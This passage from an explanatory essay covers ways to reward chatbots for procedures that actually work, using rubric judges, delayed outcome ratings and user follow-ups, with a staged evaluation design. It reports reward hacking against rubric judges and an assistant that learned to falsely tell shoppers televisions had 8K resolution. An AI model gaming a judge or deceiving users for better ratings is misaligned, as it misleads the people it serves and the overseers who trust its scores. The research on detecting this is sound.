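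This is how a model could learn to add boilerplate checks. "Make sure everything is working properly" after every step sounds like a state check, but it gives the reader nothing to look for. Fan and Yoon had the judge score whether a response met the requirement, whether it included the required content and whether evidence supported that content. They gave credit only for the lowest of the three scores. They also had a small model answer factual questions using only the response's text, and kept only the questions it couldn't answer without that text. A similar test could help with procedures, because a small model that can't answer a question about the right boiler pressure without the procedure can answer it only if the steps include the pressure.

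These measures, together with changes to the rubrics during training, raised accuracy on one medical benchmark by 6 to 20 points compared with using a fixed judge. The gain on a harder benchmark was about 3 points.

Fan and Yoon's method can also help make a reward depend on how well an answer fits its reader. They paired each request with a copy in which one fact had changed, such as the patient's age, and scored each answer against a rubric for its own version. For the radiator instructions, one request could come from a beginner and the other from someone who has bled twenty radiators, or from a tenant with steam heating, for whom the whole procedure is wrong. A model that gives everyone the same answer would lose points on at least one request in each pair.

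Other researchers have proposed further safeguards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and adds known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds that as rubric training continues, quality on requests unlike those in training rises and then falls. Its remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training. These methods make a rubric harder to game, but none of them measures whether people succeed when they use the answers.

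### Training on what happens afterwards

Another approach is to ask for feedback later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who rate advice immediately are rating their prediction of how things will turn out, which the advice itself can distort. A chatbot can then earn good ratings by making people too optimistic.

One study tested how the timing of ratings affects what a shopping assistant learns. A language model played a customer who asked about products, chose one and rated the chat. In one version the customer rated it immediately, and in the other only after learning whether the product met their requirement, an outcome the model also simulated. The assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

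Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one of the two assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating right after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Someone who looked only at the ratings right after the chat would have seen no difference between the assistants.

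Outcomes are much easier to simulate for shopping advice than for radiator repairs. The shopping simulator only had to look up whether a television had the required feature, while a repair simulator would have to predict both how the plumbing behaves and what mistakes a nervous beginner makes. Liang and colleagues show that simulated outcomes help even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the assistant's advice can't influence those outcomes. But if the assistant and the simulator make the same error about how a valve works, the training won't correct it.

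Users sometimes say in the conversation whether a procedure worked. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training on the messages people send after an answer. If someone writes that the radiator valve won't turn, the model recalculates how likely each word of its earlier answer is, given that message. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, and training makes the model less likely to use them next time. This takes little extra effort, but many people send nothing more, whether they gave up or succeeded. A chatbot could ask later whether the radiator is warm at the top, though the people who reply may not be typical.

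### The case for keeping preferences

Balepur and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence against relying on people's preferences to judge procedures, but they don't want to abandon preferences. They warn that training only on what helps people would be paternalistic, and suggest presenting helpful procedures in ways people like.

There are good reasons to give weight to users' preferences. People who ask for help in their own home have a right to a style they enjoy, whether that is a friendly tone, a numbered list or three blunt lines. Style also affects whether they read the instructions at all, and a procedure that works in trials is useless to someone who closes it after one sentence. Preferences may also reflect how much effort the instructions took to follow and how confident the user felt, which success rates don't measure. For many requests, such as how to plan a pleasant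 weekend, success is hard to define.

However, combining many people's preferences creates its own problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average satisfaction that a training method achieves with the best possible average. It proves that common methods, which assume a single set of preferences, can fall far short of the best average when people differ, and that in some settings the shortfall has no limit. Training could favor a shorter style that most people like slightly better, even if it leaves a minority stuck. Respecting people's style preferences therefore means adapting to each person, which a single reward model for everyone doesn't do.

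Developers could let preferences decide between procedures that seem to work about equally well. If a user asks for only three lines, the chatbot should write three but keep anything that could lead to injury or damage if left out. For the radiator, that would include the instructions to turn the heating off first and not to unscrew the valve completely.

Published guidelines for AI models allow for criteria based on this research. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* describes an earlier version of the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave. That version had a section called "Use appropriate style", which gave default guidance on formatting and delivery aimed at clarity and usability. The current version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026, centres on five values instead.

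According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update removes much of the spec's detailed style guidance and adds a section on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. Length and format therefore depend more on the model's judgment of the situation, which suits procedures better than a fixed limit would. For example, a chatbot that remembers which boiler someone has could give the exact steps for topping it up.

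Under the Spec, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That supports explaining a step to someone who wants to learn and giving a short answer to someone who doesn't. But a judge needs more specific questions to score an answer against such broad aims, and developers still have to find out which answers achieve those aims.

### A staged design

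How best to combine the different kinds of evidence depends partly on what they cost. Chang and colleagues spent about $15 to score 7,000 procedures with GPT-5, or a fifth of a cent per procedure. Paying three trained people to read and mark 200 procedures cost $3,600, or $18 per procedure. The user study by Balepur and colleagues cost $4,000 for 4,388 attempts, less than a dollar per attempt, but those tasks took at most three minutes and needed only a screen. If a radiator trial cost $30 per person, comparing two versions with 580 people would cost over $17,000.

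In the first stage, a judge would check every procedure for critical failures. A procedure with a critical failure should get no reward, however well it does on length and format. This would prevent the ties in How2Score's training. The judge should know as much as possible about the reader's equipment and country, because a reference procedure may not fit them.

In the second stage, a strong judge with a description of the reader would apply the rubric to many of the procedures that pass. Developers would first validate the rubric against people's results, and drop or reword any question that doesn't predict them. They could audit the judge with Fan and Yoon's deletion test, removing the state checks from some procedures to see whether the judge stops giving credit for them. They could then use preferences to choose between versions with similar scores.

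In the third stage, people would carry out a sample of the procedures. Part of the sample should be random, since only a random sample shows how often the chatbot's procedures work overall. The rest could be procedures whose trials would be most informative, in line with Balepur and colleagues' proposal to collect outcomes for selected cases. Good candidates are procedures on which the rubric and readers' preferences disagree, and common tasks in which a mistake has serious consequences. For dangerous tasks, people would need a safe mock-up or an expert standing by.

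Developers would have to repeat the third stage after each round of training. A rubric that predicted success for the old model's procedures may not do so for the new one's, because training has pushed the new model toward whatever the judge rewards. Developers should therefore keep some of the trial results out of training and use them only as a check. If rubric scores have gone up by ten points but users get no more radiators warm than before, the model has learned to score better without writing more usable procedures.
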